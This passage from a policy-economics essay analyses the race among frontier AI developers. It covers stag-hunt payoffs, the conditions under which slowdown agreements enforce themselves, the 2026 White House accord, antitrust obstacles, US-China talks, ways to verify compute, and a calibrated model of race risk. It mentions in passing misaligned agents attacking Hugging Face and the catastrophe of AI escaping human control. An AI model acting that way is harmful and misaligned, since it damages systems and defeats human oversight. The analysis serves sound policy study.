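Suppose they are right, and that a race by either side or both lowers each side's score by 1.5 points because of the extra danger. Racing alone then scores 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. But if the rival races, a side that holds back scores −1.5, and one that also races scores 0.5. These payoffs turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and each side should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that the other will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but consider such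 certainty implausible.

Their conclusion that racing is in nobody's interest is therefore too strong when a developer has good reason to distrust its rivals. It is more convincing when a developer races because it underestimates the danger or overestimates the prize. Better evidence about the risk could persuade that developer to slow down without a fine, provided its rivals accept the evidence too.

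## What would make an agreement to slow down enforceable

An agreement enforces itself if no party expects to gain by breaking it. A developer that secretly returns to full speed gains until its rivals find out, and loses after they respond. Let G be its gain in each month of cheating, n the number of months before the others find out, P a penalty it pays at that point, and L its loss in every later month because the agreement has collapsed. Let d be the value today of a dollar due next month. It is less than 1 because people prefer to have money sooner, and because the agreement might end for some other reason. Cheating does not pay if

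G × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d) < dⁿ × [P + L / (1 − d)]

The left side is the total gain before detection, and the right side is everything the developer loses afterwards, both in today's money.

Suppose cheating brings in $100 million a month and the collapse of the agreement costs the cheater $50 million a month. In the first row of the table, detection takes six months, there is no penalty and d is 0.9. Each later row changes one of these.

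| What changes | Gain from cheating | Later loss | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $469 million | $266 million | No |
| Detection takes three months | $271 million | $365 million | Yes |
| The cheater pays $500 million | $469 million | $531 million | Yes |
| d is 0.95 | $530 million | $735 million | Yes |

The last row represents a longer horizon. If d is below 1 only because the agreement might end, a d of 0.9 means the agreement would last about ten months on average, and a d of 0.95 about twenty. A fixed end date weakens the agreement, because in the final month a developer has no future cooperation to lose. Everyone expects cheating in that month, so nobody has much reason to comply in the month before, and so on back to the start.

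In the table, the cheater's advantage disappears once the cheating is discovered. With AI it may not, because the cheater keeps the better model. Suppose detection takes three months but the lead is still worth $30 million a month afterwards. The cheater's later loss then falls to $146 million, and cheating pays again. A fine of $180 million would fix this, as would a rule that made the cheater stop until the others caught up. If three months of secret work could decide the race permanently, the agreement would have to prevent cheating altogether.

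Rivals must also be willing to carry out their threat. If the only punishment for cheating is to restart a dangerous race, they may tolerate it. A penalty that hurts only the cheater is more credible. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* suggests one. Developers and governments would tell a public authority in advance how they would respond to particular warning signs, and could post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act. A $500 million bond would have the same effect as the fine in the table, and the authority would already hold the money.

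The parties also need to agree on where the danger begins. The same paper cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When players did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. Developers are in a similar position because nobody knows what level of capability is too dangerous.

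### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) The accord sets out four layers of controls (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including the risk that they hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. An external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive reports from all of them.

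The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves important questions unanswered.

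The companies have since set a deadline of 31 December for hiring external auditors, and January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. It will be easy to spot a company that misses the first deadline, but harder to spot one that hires a lenient auditor.

Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. A developer could double its pace without breaking any of its promises, so auditors would have no cheating to detect, and in Gan's model the accord does not slow the race. If the companies or Congress later added a speed limit, the auditors would already know each company's systems and could check whether it was complying.

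### Amodei's plan and its critics

The accord came about two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that development could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. Second, the attack on Hugging Face showed what a large group of misaligned agents will do. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's computing power and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

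The plan has three steps. First, each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that Anthropic has since given METR, so that they can report incidents and check whether the developer keeps its promises. Amodei compares these evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough that researchers can learn a lot by studying them.

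In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace for the most capable models. Amodei still rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable.

These proposals would supply most of what the accord lacks. A speed limit would define cheating, evaluators would shorten the time it takes to detect, and a law could punish it. The limit should come first, because without one the evaluators can report only that a developer is moving fast, and its rivals might respond by speeding up.

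Fudenberg and Koh note that Demis Hassabis joined Sam Altman and Elon Musk in backing the idea of pacing. Employees of leading AI companies had already asked the US government, in the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The 1,171 employees who signed included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, and the number later passed 1,300. The signatories did not ask for a slowdown itself, and their letter says that the tools for one do not yet exist.

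John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the employees' letter partly to help establish "common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. That aim makes sense if the developers are in a stag hunt. A letter from employees is weaker evidence than a commitment from their employers, but a chief scientist who signed publicly would find it awkward to argue against a slowdown later.

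Critics suspect that the leading companies would benefit too much from a slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among those who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's view that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race and was about to sell shares to the public.

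A leader's bad motive for proposing a slowdown would be a good reason for someone else to set the limit, though it would not make the proposal wrong. The type of limit also affects who benefits. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If everyone halves their speed, the rival will need a year to reach the leader's present position, so the slowdown protects the leader. A ceiling on capability that rises only as safety research improves would shrink the lead, because the leader would reach it first and have to wait while the others caught up.

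The second type also resembles pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In that model, a firm that has fallen behind develops at full speed, while the leader advances a limited distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until the research or its rival catches up. A leader that proposed such a ceiling would be giving up something valuable, which would address much of the critics' suspicion. The ceiling would not help a start-up that could not afford the required audits, so a fair rule would also have to exempt developers whose models are far below it.

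### Safety policies with an exit

Some developers have already written down how they would respond to a less careful rival, usually by relaxing their own safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under Google DeepMind's vaguer 2025 framework, the company's adoption of its measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* observes that Anthropic also reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous level of capability without them.

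A conditional promise can support cooperation if it deters rivals from behaving badly. Clauses that let a developer drop its safeguards when a rival does probably won't deter a careless developer, which has little to fear if more careful ones may spend less on safety. They also make the whole group depend on its least careful member. If each of four developers independently has a 95% chance of keeping its safeguards for a year, there is a 19% chance that at least one will drop them, which would allow the other three to follow.

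The clauses have a reasonable purpose, since one developer's safeguards achieve less when criminals can use a rival's model instead. But safeguards against a developer losing control of its own agents are just as useful after a rival drops its safeguards. Developers could limit the clauses to safeguards that a rival's carelessness has made pointless. They could also promise to adopt stricter limits as soon as named rivals did, which would give those rivals the assurance they need in a stag hunt.

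### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Amodei warns that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The problem is antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a plain agreement between competitors to limit output without considering its benefits. They judge less suspicious agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Companies that break the law may have to pay customers three times their losses, and executives can go to prison.

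Developers that agreed to delay new models would be limiting output. Suppose a new model would cut the price of a task from $10 to $4, and customers buy 100 million of these tasks during a three-month delay. The delay costs them $600 million. If testing the model during those months spares the public $10 billion of expected harm, the agreement is well worth having, but a court might refuse to count that benefit in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Court replied that anyone who thinks competition itself is harmful should take the argument to Congress.

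One reason for this strictness is that an agreement presented as cooperation for the public good can protect companies from having to compete on safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay equipment that would reduce pollution. The carmakers settled the case without admitting it.

American antitrust law treats joint research more leniently. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and partners that notify the government in time are liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. Developers could therefore jointly develop a method for detecting deceptive models with fairly little legal risk. But the act does not cover a deal that restricts the partners' other research, unless the restriction is needed to protect confidential information,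 so it would not protect a promise to train more slowly. A 2004 amendment extends similar protection to organisations that write standards, but not to the companies that take part in them.

The regular meetings promised in the White House accord therefore carry the least antitrust risk when the companies discuss how to test a model, and the most when they discuss when to release one. Trump's signature gives the companies little protection, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' knowledge and approval did not make a scheme among oil companies legal. Companies have also had less guidance since December 2024, when the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

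Developers have several ways around the problem. They can lobby together for a law that slows all of them down, because antitrust law does not punish companies for petitioning the government. They can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, although a favourable answer would not stop customers from suing. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives the companies a legal defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic, but it is less obvious that slowing down AI counts as national defence.

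Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, as Friedman would if necessary. Under a broad exemption, developers that could freely discuss their plans might also divide up customers or keep prices high, as critics fear. A narrower exemption could cover only limits on training and release, require a government official at every meeting, and expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it. A law that imposed a common rule would be simpler. Developers would then be obeying the law rather than an agreement among themselves, and the government would choose the limit.

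### Rival governments

Neither a common rule in the United States nor American liability law would bind a developer in China. A subsidy for safety research makes careful work cheaper, but it doesn't make anyone in another country slow down. China faces the same problem with American developers. An agreement between the two governments would have to be self-enforcing, because no court above them could impose a fine.

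Whether an agreement could be enforced depends partly on what each government thinks it would lose by coming second. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, much of the enthusiasm for racing comes from the belief that the first country to build AGI will gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for complete world domination. If that is true, a country that cheated successfully would never face the later losses that are supposed to deter cheating. They doubt the belief, but even if they are right, a government that holds it may race because of it.

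Trade restrictions are one possible penalty. The United States already limits sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Amodei wants to keep those limits while seeking an agreement on safety. The limits give the United States more time, because a rival with fewer chips takes longer to catch up. But they weaken the threat of trade penalties, because a government cannot punish cheating with a restriction it has already imposed. The United States could offer to relax the limits as a reward for complying, but China could then use the extra chips to race.

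Sabotage is a harsher penalty. Fudenberg and Koh cite two proposals to sustain cooperation between the United States and China by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. This threat adds a large P to the formula without requiring a court. But a government that mistook an ordinary data centre for a secret project could start a war, which is one of the disasters an agreement is meant to prevent.

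Talks between the United States and China have so far produced much less than this. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei cites a White House fact sheet for the reporting channel, so that part is in writing, though in a document the United States wrote alone.

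Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) adds that China's account of the talks included a reference to keeping AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included that commitment.

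Neither government has announced a limit on the speed of development, a way to check the other's behaviour or a penalty for cheating. A spoken agreement is especially fragile because each side can later give its own version of what it promised. The incident channel may still be worth having, because if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, officials could explain what had happened before anyone treated the attack as deliberate.

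Some of the pressure for an international agreement to slow AI down comes from outside government. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that a public movement called Team Human has launched to demand one. Such an agreement would need a reliable way for each side to tell whether the other had slowed down.

### Checking that a rival has slowed down

Most of the verification methods researchers have proposed focus on chips and data centres, because these are expensive, physical and hard to hide in large numbers.

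| Method | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside a company | Whether it keeps its promises | Work at places they do not visit |
| Chip sales records, satellite pictures and electricity use | How much computing power a country has | What the chips are doing |
| Tamper-resistant devices on chips | Where chips are and how they are connected | Older chips, or altered ones |
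| Records of computing work, with spot checks | Whether a data centre trained a forbidden model | Data centres nobody declared |
| Whistleblowers and spies | Secret projects | Projects that few people know about |

Placing evaluators inside companies suits an agreement between developers in one country. Governments are less likely to let foreigners read their developers' code, so an international agreement would probably start with monitoring chips. Each method covers some of another's gaps. For example, a developer could keep perfect records at its declared data centres and train a forbidden model at an undeclared one, but satellite pictures or electricity use might reveal the undeclared site.

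Inspectors can enforce an agreement with spot checks, without inspecting everything. Suppose a developer must log all its computing work, and inspectors can rerun any part of it to see whether the result matches the log. If 2% of the entries are false and the inspectors check 100 at random, their chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The developer would not have to hand over its whole training method, which makes the checks easier to accept.

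It is harder to tell which work is forbidden. As Gan explains, a developer uses the same chips to serve customers, make its models more capable and make them safer. Suppose an agreement limits research on capability to a quarter of each developer's computing power. A developer could label some of that research as safety work, and an inspector might honestly disagree about the label, because the same experiment can serve both purposes. AI agents that do research also look much like agents that work for customers. A limit on the largest training runs would be easier to check, but developers could still make progress with many smaller experiments.

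False alarms are a problem too. If nobody cheats but a monthly check wrongly reports cheating 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm within two years is 71%. An agreement that collapsed at the first alarm would probably not last that long. If the parties ignored every alarm, nobody would fear detection. They could instead respond to a first alarm with a second, independent inspection. If that inspection also had a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of two false alarms in the same month would be 0.25%, and the chance of that happening within two years would be about 6%. But a real cheater could extend its lead while the second inspection took place.

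## How much of the race each failure explains: one calibrated model

Speed limits, inspections and antitrust exemptions are worthwhile only if competition causes much of the danger. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a model to estimate how much. It separates two reasons why developers go too fast. One is the *contest*, in which a developer can win business from its rivals by getting ahead. The other is the *hazard externality*, in which a developer ignores the losses its speed could cause its rivals.

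### A race among three developers

The race starts when AI can fully automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Gan calls this period the takeoff. Each of three identical developers divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. When they race, each puts 50% into capability research and 5% into safety research, and the takeoff lasts 18 months.

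Slowing such a race takes a large cut in research. Halving the research share to 25% adds only about four months. One reason is that quadrupling computing power only doubles research speed. Another is that each developer's total computing power doubles every six months, so a slower developer reaches the later stages with more of it.

Part of the danger comes from using a risky model and grows with each month of use. The rest comes from training a more capable model and does not depend on how long the training takes. Safety research reduces both. A year of it at the usual 5% share cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two-thirds. Delay gives this research time to work but also adds months of using risky models. With Gan's numbers, the extra research reduces the danger by more than the extra months increase it.

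A catastrophe caused by any of the three developers destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps its ordinary business, and one also wins a prize that represents commercial leadership and is worth three times as much as that business. A developer that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level.

### When a developer accepts another month of delay

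Let V, the value of a month, be the proportional rise in everyone's chance of survival if all three developers take a month longer. For example, if V is 1%, the delay raises a 50% chance of survival to 50.5%.

A developer that waits alone achieves only a third of this, because the other two carry on as before. It also gets its money a month later and has a smaller chance of winning the prize. It accepts the delay if

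V/N ≥ r + k(N − 1)p/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p

Here N is the number of developers, and r is the cost of getting paid a month later, as a share of the developer's value. The strength of the contest is k, meaning that a one-month head start raises a developer's odds against each rival by a proportion of about k. The prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain is p. Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25%, k = 7.5% and p = 1/2.

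Under a common rule, all three developers wait together, so each gets the full benefit of V, none loses ground to a rival, and the only cost is that payment comes later. As a group, they therefore accept the delay if V is at least r, or 0.25%, whereas a racing developer accepts it only if V is at least 8.25%, 33 times as much.

| Part of the 8.25% | Formula | Amount per month |
|---|---|---|
| Later payment | r | 0.25% |
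| Hazard externality | (N − 1)r | 0.5% |
| Contest | k(N − 1)p | 7.5% |

The two failures multiply each other, so the contest does not explain nearly everything on its own, though it seems to. A developer that arrives a month early gains 0.25% from earlier payment and 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize, or 2.75% in all. It also counts only a third of the hazard it creates, which has the same effect as tripling the gain, to 8.25%. The 7.5% in the table is the 2.5% tripled, so two-thirds of it is there only because developers ignore their rivals' losses.

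### What happens without each failure

Gan calculates how fast the developers would go without one failure or the other.

| Situation | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

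Moving from the race to the common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers it by 63 points, or 91% of the total reduction. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it by 42 points, and removing the contest afterwards adds only 27, or 39% of the total. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

Ending the contest would lower the risk by 27 points if developers already had to pay for their rivals' losses and by 63 if they did not, so there is no generally right order in which to count the two failures. Either change alone would achieve most of the reduction that both would achieve together, because racing at this speed requires both failures.

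The split also depends on how dangerous the race is. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Lowest V at which a racing developer waits | 8.25% | 1.7% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
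| Average | 65% | 44% |

In both columns, Gan assumes that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, and works out how strong the contest must be to explain that share. When the race is less dangerous, a month of delay prevents less harm, so a weaker incentive is enough to make developers hurry. Later payment and the hazard externality, which together come to 0.75%, then explain much more of their behaviour, and all of it when the full-speed risk is about 12%.

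People who disagree about which failure matters most may therefore be disagreeing about how large the risk is. Someone who expects a 75% chance of catastrophe has good reason to blame the contest, while someone who expects 10% can explain why developers race without it. Gan notes that AI researchers' median estimates in surveys are between 5% and 10%. But those estimates are not for a full-speed race, which should be more dangerous than the average future.

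### Remedies in the model

The table shows what several remedies would achieve if the full-speed risk were 75%.

| Remedy | Share of computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| Safety research becomes 25% more productive | 61% | 66% |
| One developer slows to the common rule's pace | 35% (its rivals) | 57% |
| Every developer puts 25% into safety research | 75% | 53.6% |
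| Common rule that delays progress by at most a year | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |
| Every developer publishes its capability research at once | 0.06% | 6% |

Putting 25% of computing power into safety research, five times the usual share, would cut the risk to about 46% if developers kept their capability research at half. Instead they speed up, because safer development means a month of delay prevents less harm, while the reward for getting ahead is unchanged. As a result, the risk falls only to 53.6%.

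In the model, developers respond by putting the other 75% into capability research and serving no customers. This is too extreme because Gan leaves customer revenue out of the developers' calculations, so they lose nothing by turning customers away. Real developers need that revenue and would probably speed up less.

Public funding might make safety research more productive, but this has the same drawback. If each month of research produced 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% with developers moving at their old speed, but only to 66% once they responded by racing faster. In the cases Gan tested, faster racing cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit.

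This response, called *risk compensation*, can be stronger than Gan estimates. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of an earlier model by Robert Trager and colleagues, explains that competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. A developer already going as fast as it can cannot respond this way, so a small improvement in safety may help more with reckless developers than with moderately careful ones. Gan's estimate is more encouraging for public funding because most of the benefit remains.

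A rule that stopped developers from speeding up would preserve all of it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a single developer that takes extra computing power for safety from its customers and keeps capability research at half. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff period, the risk falls from 75% to 51%. The developer should do more of the extra safety research early, when computing power is worth less to customers and the results can protect every later model.

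Some proposals combine both kinds of rule. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), a set of ideas for American regulation, suggests that developers put at least 25% of their computing power into safety research and at least 70% into serving customers, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. In Gan's model, a common limit of 5% would cut the risk to 40% even without extra safety research. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so the proposal's own forecasts treat the limit as equivalent to 10%, which would leave a risk of 52%. The extra safety research should lower both figures.

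To avoid disputes about what counts as safety research, the proposal would require developers to publish nearly all of the work they do with that 25%. A developer that secretly used the 25% for capability research would pay the whole cost but have to share the results with its rivals.

Gan applies the same idea to capability research. If every developer published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would disappear too. A developer that keeps its findings private gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger. When all three developers share their findings, one developer's extra work also brings only a third of the progress, so it chooses the same balance of speed and danger that a common rule would set. The free-riding that leaves safety research underfunded would then slow capability research.

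Real publication would fall well short of this. Developers could publish late or keep their best work private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published. Gan also only models catastrophes caused by AI systems that escape human control, which leaves out criminals and terrorists who might use the findings. Publication could easily make that danger worse, so the 6% in the table is a poor guide to what an actual publication rule would do.

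Audits like those in the White House accord would not slow the race, but they could lead to more or better safety research. The 53.6% and 66% in the table give some idea of what such research might achieve, though Gan does not model how well audits work.

One country acting alone also could not lower the risk to 6%, as the common rule does. That rule puts 0.06% of computing power into capability research, which is close to a complete pause, and the takeoff period ends within six years only because computing power grows almost 3,000-fold. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. A rule that bound only American developers might therefore delay progress by a year at most, and the best such rule leaves a risk of 47%.

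### More developers, and one that holds back

In Gan's model, two developers would put 11% of their computing power into capability research and run a 53% risk. With four or five, the share rises to its maximum of 95% and the risk to 81%, because each developer has more rivals to take business from and takes into account a smaller part of the hazard. These figures assume that, at a given speed, the industry is equally dangerous however many developers it contains. If each new developer instead adds its own hazard, more developers don't necessarily make each one go faster, but the total risk still rises as the number of developers grows from one to five.

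*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect a loss from reaching AGI. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

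Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of competitors is above or below the critical number. With few competitors, firms may put enough of the extra resources into safety to make the race less dangerous.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study a related question, the price of computing power. Suppose that 1% more computing power for safety raises the odds of avoiding a disaster by a%, that 1% more for performance makes a model b% more capable, and that each 1% gain in capability lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by t%. If the developers are identical, making computing power more expensive reduces the risk only when

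t > a/b

When this holds, cheaper computing power for everyone makes the race more dangerous. A very large subsidy to a single developer reduces the risk, because its rivals can no longer compete, which leaves it free to be careful. A subsidy to a developer that is only slightly more cautious than its rivals often increases the risk.

Both papers suggest that a race between fewer, richer developers can be safer. In Gan's model, going from three developers to two lowers the risk about as much as requiring every developer to put 25% of its computing power into safety research. But Gan's model has no prices, so it leaves out what customers would lose if two developers merged.

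It is more doubtful whether one developer can slow the others by going first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when a firm credibly commits to caution, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, when one developer slows down a little, its rivals do the same only if the prize is worth more than three times a developer's ordinary business. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. Gan sets it at exactly three times, so a small step has no effect on rivals' speed.

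A large step by one developer does have some effect. If it slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Most of the reduction comes from the developer's own restraint, since the risk would fall to 61% even if its rivals did not respond. But the developer's chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about one in a hundred.

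### How far to trust the numbers

Gan presents the results as a scenario, not as estimates of the actual risk. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the three developers come from AI Futures Project, which gave them "for the sake of example". The same example supposes that strict safety assessments could lower the risk to 40%, and Gan uses this figure to work out how much a month of safety research achieves. The results depend heavily on that monthly effect. If developers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

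Gan also assumes the speed of the race, setting the share of computing power that developers put into capability research at one half. Gan then attributes to the contest whatever part of that share later payment and the hazard externality cannot explain, so any other reason to hurry would also count as part of the contest. For example, a founder who believed the risk was 10% when it was really 75% might race just as fast with no prize to win, but this method would still attribute that speed to the contest.

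The exact speed matters less. In the companion paper, Gan cites one leading developer's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to something other than serving paying customers. Some of that would have gone to safety research or other internal work. If racing developers put 75% into capability research instead of 50%, the risk would be 79%, and removing the contest first would close 92% of the gap instead of 91%.

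Changing other assumptions affects the results more. If the prize made up a quarter of what developers stand to gain instead of half, they would put only 8% into capability research and run a 49% risk. If the takeoff period lasted less than about 13 months, no strength of contest would make them choose a 50% share. With the contest as strong as before, they would put the maximum 95% into capability research.

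Each developer in the model also picks one research share and keeps it throughout, so it cannot reward a rival for slowing down or punish one that cheats. The model therefore excludes the self-enforcing restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe, which probably makes a voluntary slowdown look harder than it is.

The model's largest omission is harm to the public. Gan's common rule would maximize the three developers' combined earnings, but it leaves out everyone else's losses. The model therefore understates the externality, and even the common rule's pace may be too fast for society.

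### A charge that would match the common rule

Gan does not calculate how large a charge for harm would have to be to stop the race, but the condition for accepting delay implies an answer. Suppose a government leaves the contest alone and makes a developer pay c times its own value if it causes a catastrophe. The developer would lose its own value anyway, so a catastrophe now costs it 1 + c times as much. It accepts a month of delay if

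(1 + c) × V ≥ 8.25%

To match the common rule, it has to accept the delay whenever V is at least 0.25%:

1 + c = 8.25 / 0.25 = 33

The charge would therefore have to be 32 times the developer's own value. Smaller charges would have these effects if developers believed they would have to pay.

| Charge, as a multiple of the developer's value | Lowest V at which it waits | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
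| 0 | 8.25% | 75% |
| 2 | 2.75% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.75% | 12% |
| 32 | 0.25% | 6% |

A charge of twice the developer's value covers only the losses of its two rivals. In the example of the three-month delay, a disaster did $1 trillion of harm to others, ten times the developer's $100 billion value. Charging for that harm would cut the risk to 12%, the same level as abolishing the contest would. When the model includes public harm on this scale, little reason remains to prioritize the contest. For a catastrophe that killed everyone, the full charge would be far more than 32 times the developer's value, and developers would go even more slowly than under the common rule.

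If the full-speed risk is 25%, a charge of about six times the developer's value is enough to match the common rule. In Tan's model, where deploying the AI creates the prize, a charge of only twice one player's loss is enough. In Gan's model, somebody wins the prize at any speed, so hurrying only takes it from a rival, and the charge has to outweigh the incentive to do so.

No court could collect these charges after the catastrophe, because the developer would already have lost everything. Tan concedes that courts cannot enforce liability after an existential disaster but argues that it still deters developers, because they cannot know in advance whether a failure would be that bad. This argument works only for failures that leave the developer with money to pay.

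The government would have to charge in advance. For a developer worth $100 billion, the price would be $32 billion for each percentage point of risk. Even at the common rule's pace, the developer would add about two points and owe $64 billion. The government could return the money as a fixed sum without weakening the incentive to slow down, since the developer would still pay more for any extra risk. But to set each developer's charge, the government would need to know how much risk that developer was adding. Under a common rule, it would have to judge the danger only once, to set the limit, and could then check how each developer used its computing power.

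## Four policy decisions on which the diagnoses disagree

Each explanation leads to different predictions about how developers and their customers behave, so some observations could help decide between them.

| Question | What "yes" would suggest | What "no" would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Would a developer with no rivals take the same risk? | Harm to others | Racing |
| Would customers pay more for verified safety? | Hidden information | Harm to others |
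| Do developers adopt published safety methods unprompted? | Safety research as a public good | Harm to others, or racing |
| Do developers slow down when their rivals do? | Racing that assurance could stop | Harm to others, or racing that only penalties could stop |

Every leading AI developer has rivals, so the best evidence on the first question comes from other industries. An electricity company usually has no competitor for the power lines in its area. Yet Pacific Gas and Electric neglected an old line in California, which started a fire in 2018 that killed 85 people. The company filed for bankruptcy within three months, facing about $30 billion in claims. Companies can therefore be reckless when the harm falls on others, even without a race. In AI, some failures also seem too easy to fix for racing to be the whole explanation. OpenAI took 54 days to record the breach of Australia's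 Medicare site, though better records of what its agents were doing would probably not have delayed any of its models. But a company in a hurry may also neglect easy precautions because its staff are busy.

There is little direct evidence on whether customers would pay more for verified safety. A California law signed in September 2026 may provide some. It requires the state to set up a system by 2028 for approving organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, but the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not oblige any developer to hire one. If many developers pay for verification anyway, they probably expect customers to value it. They might also want it as evidence for a future lawsuit, so this will be an imperfect test of customer demand.

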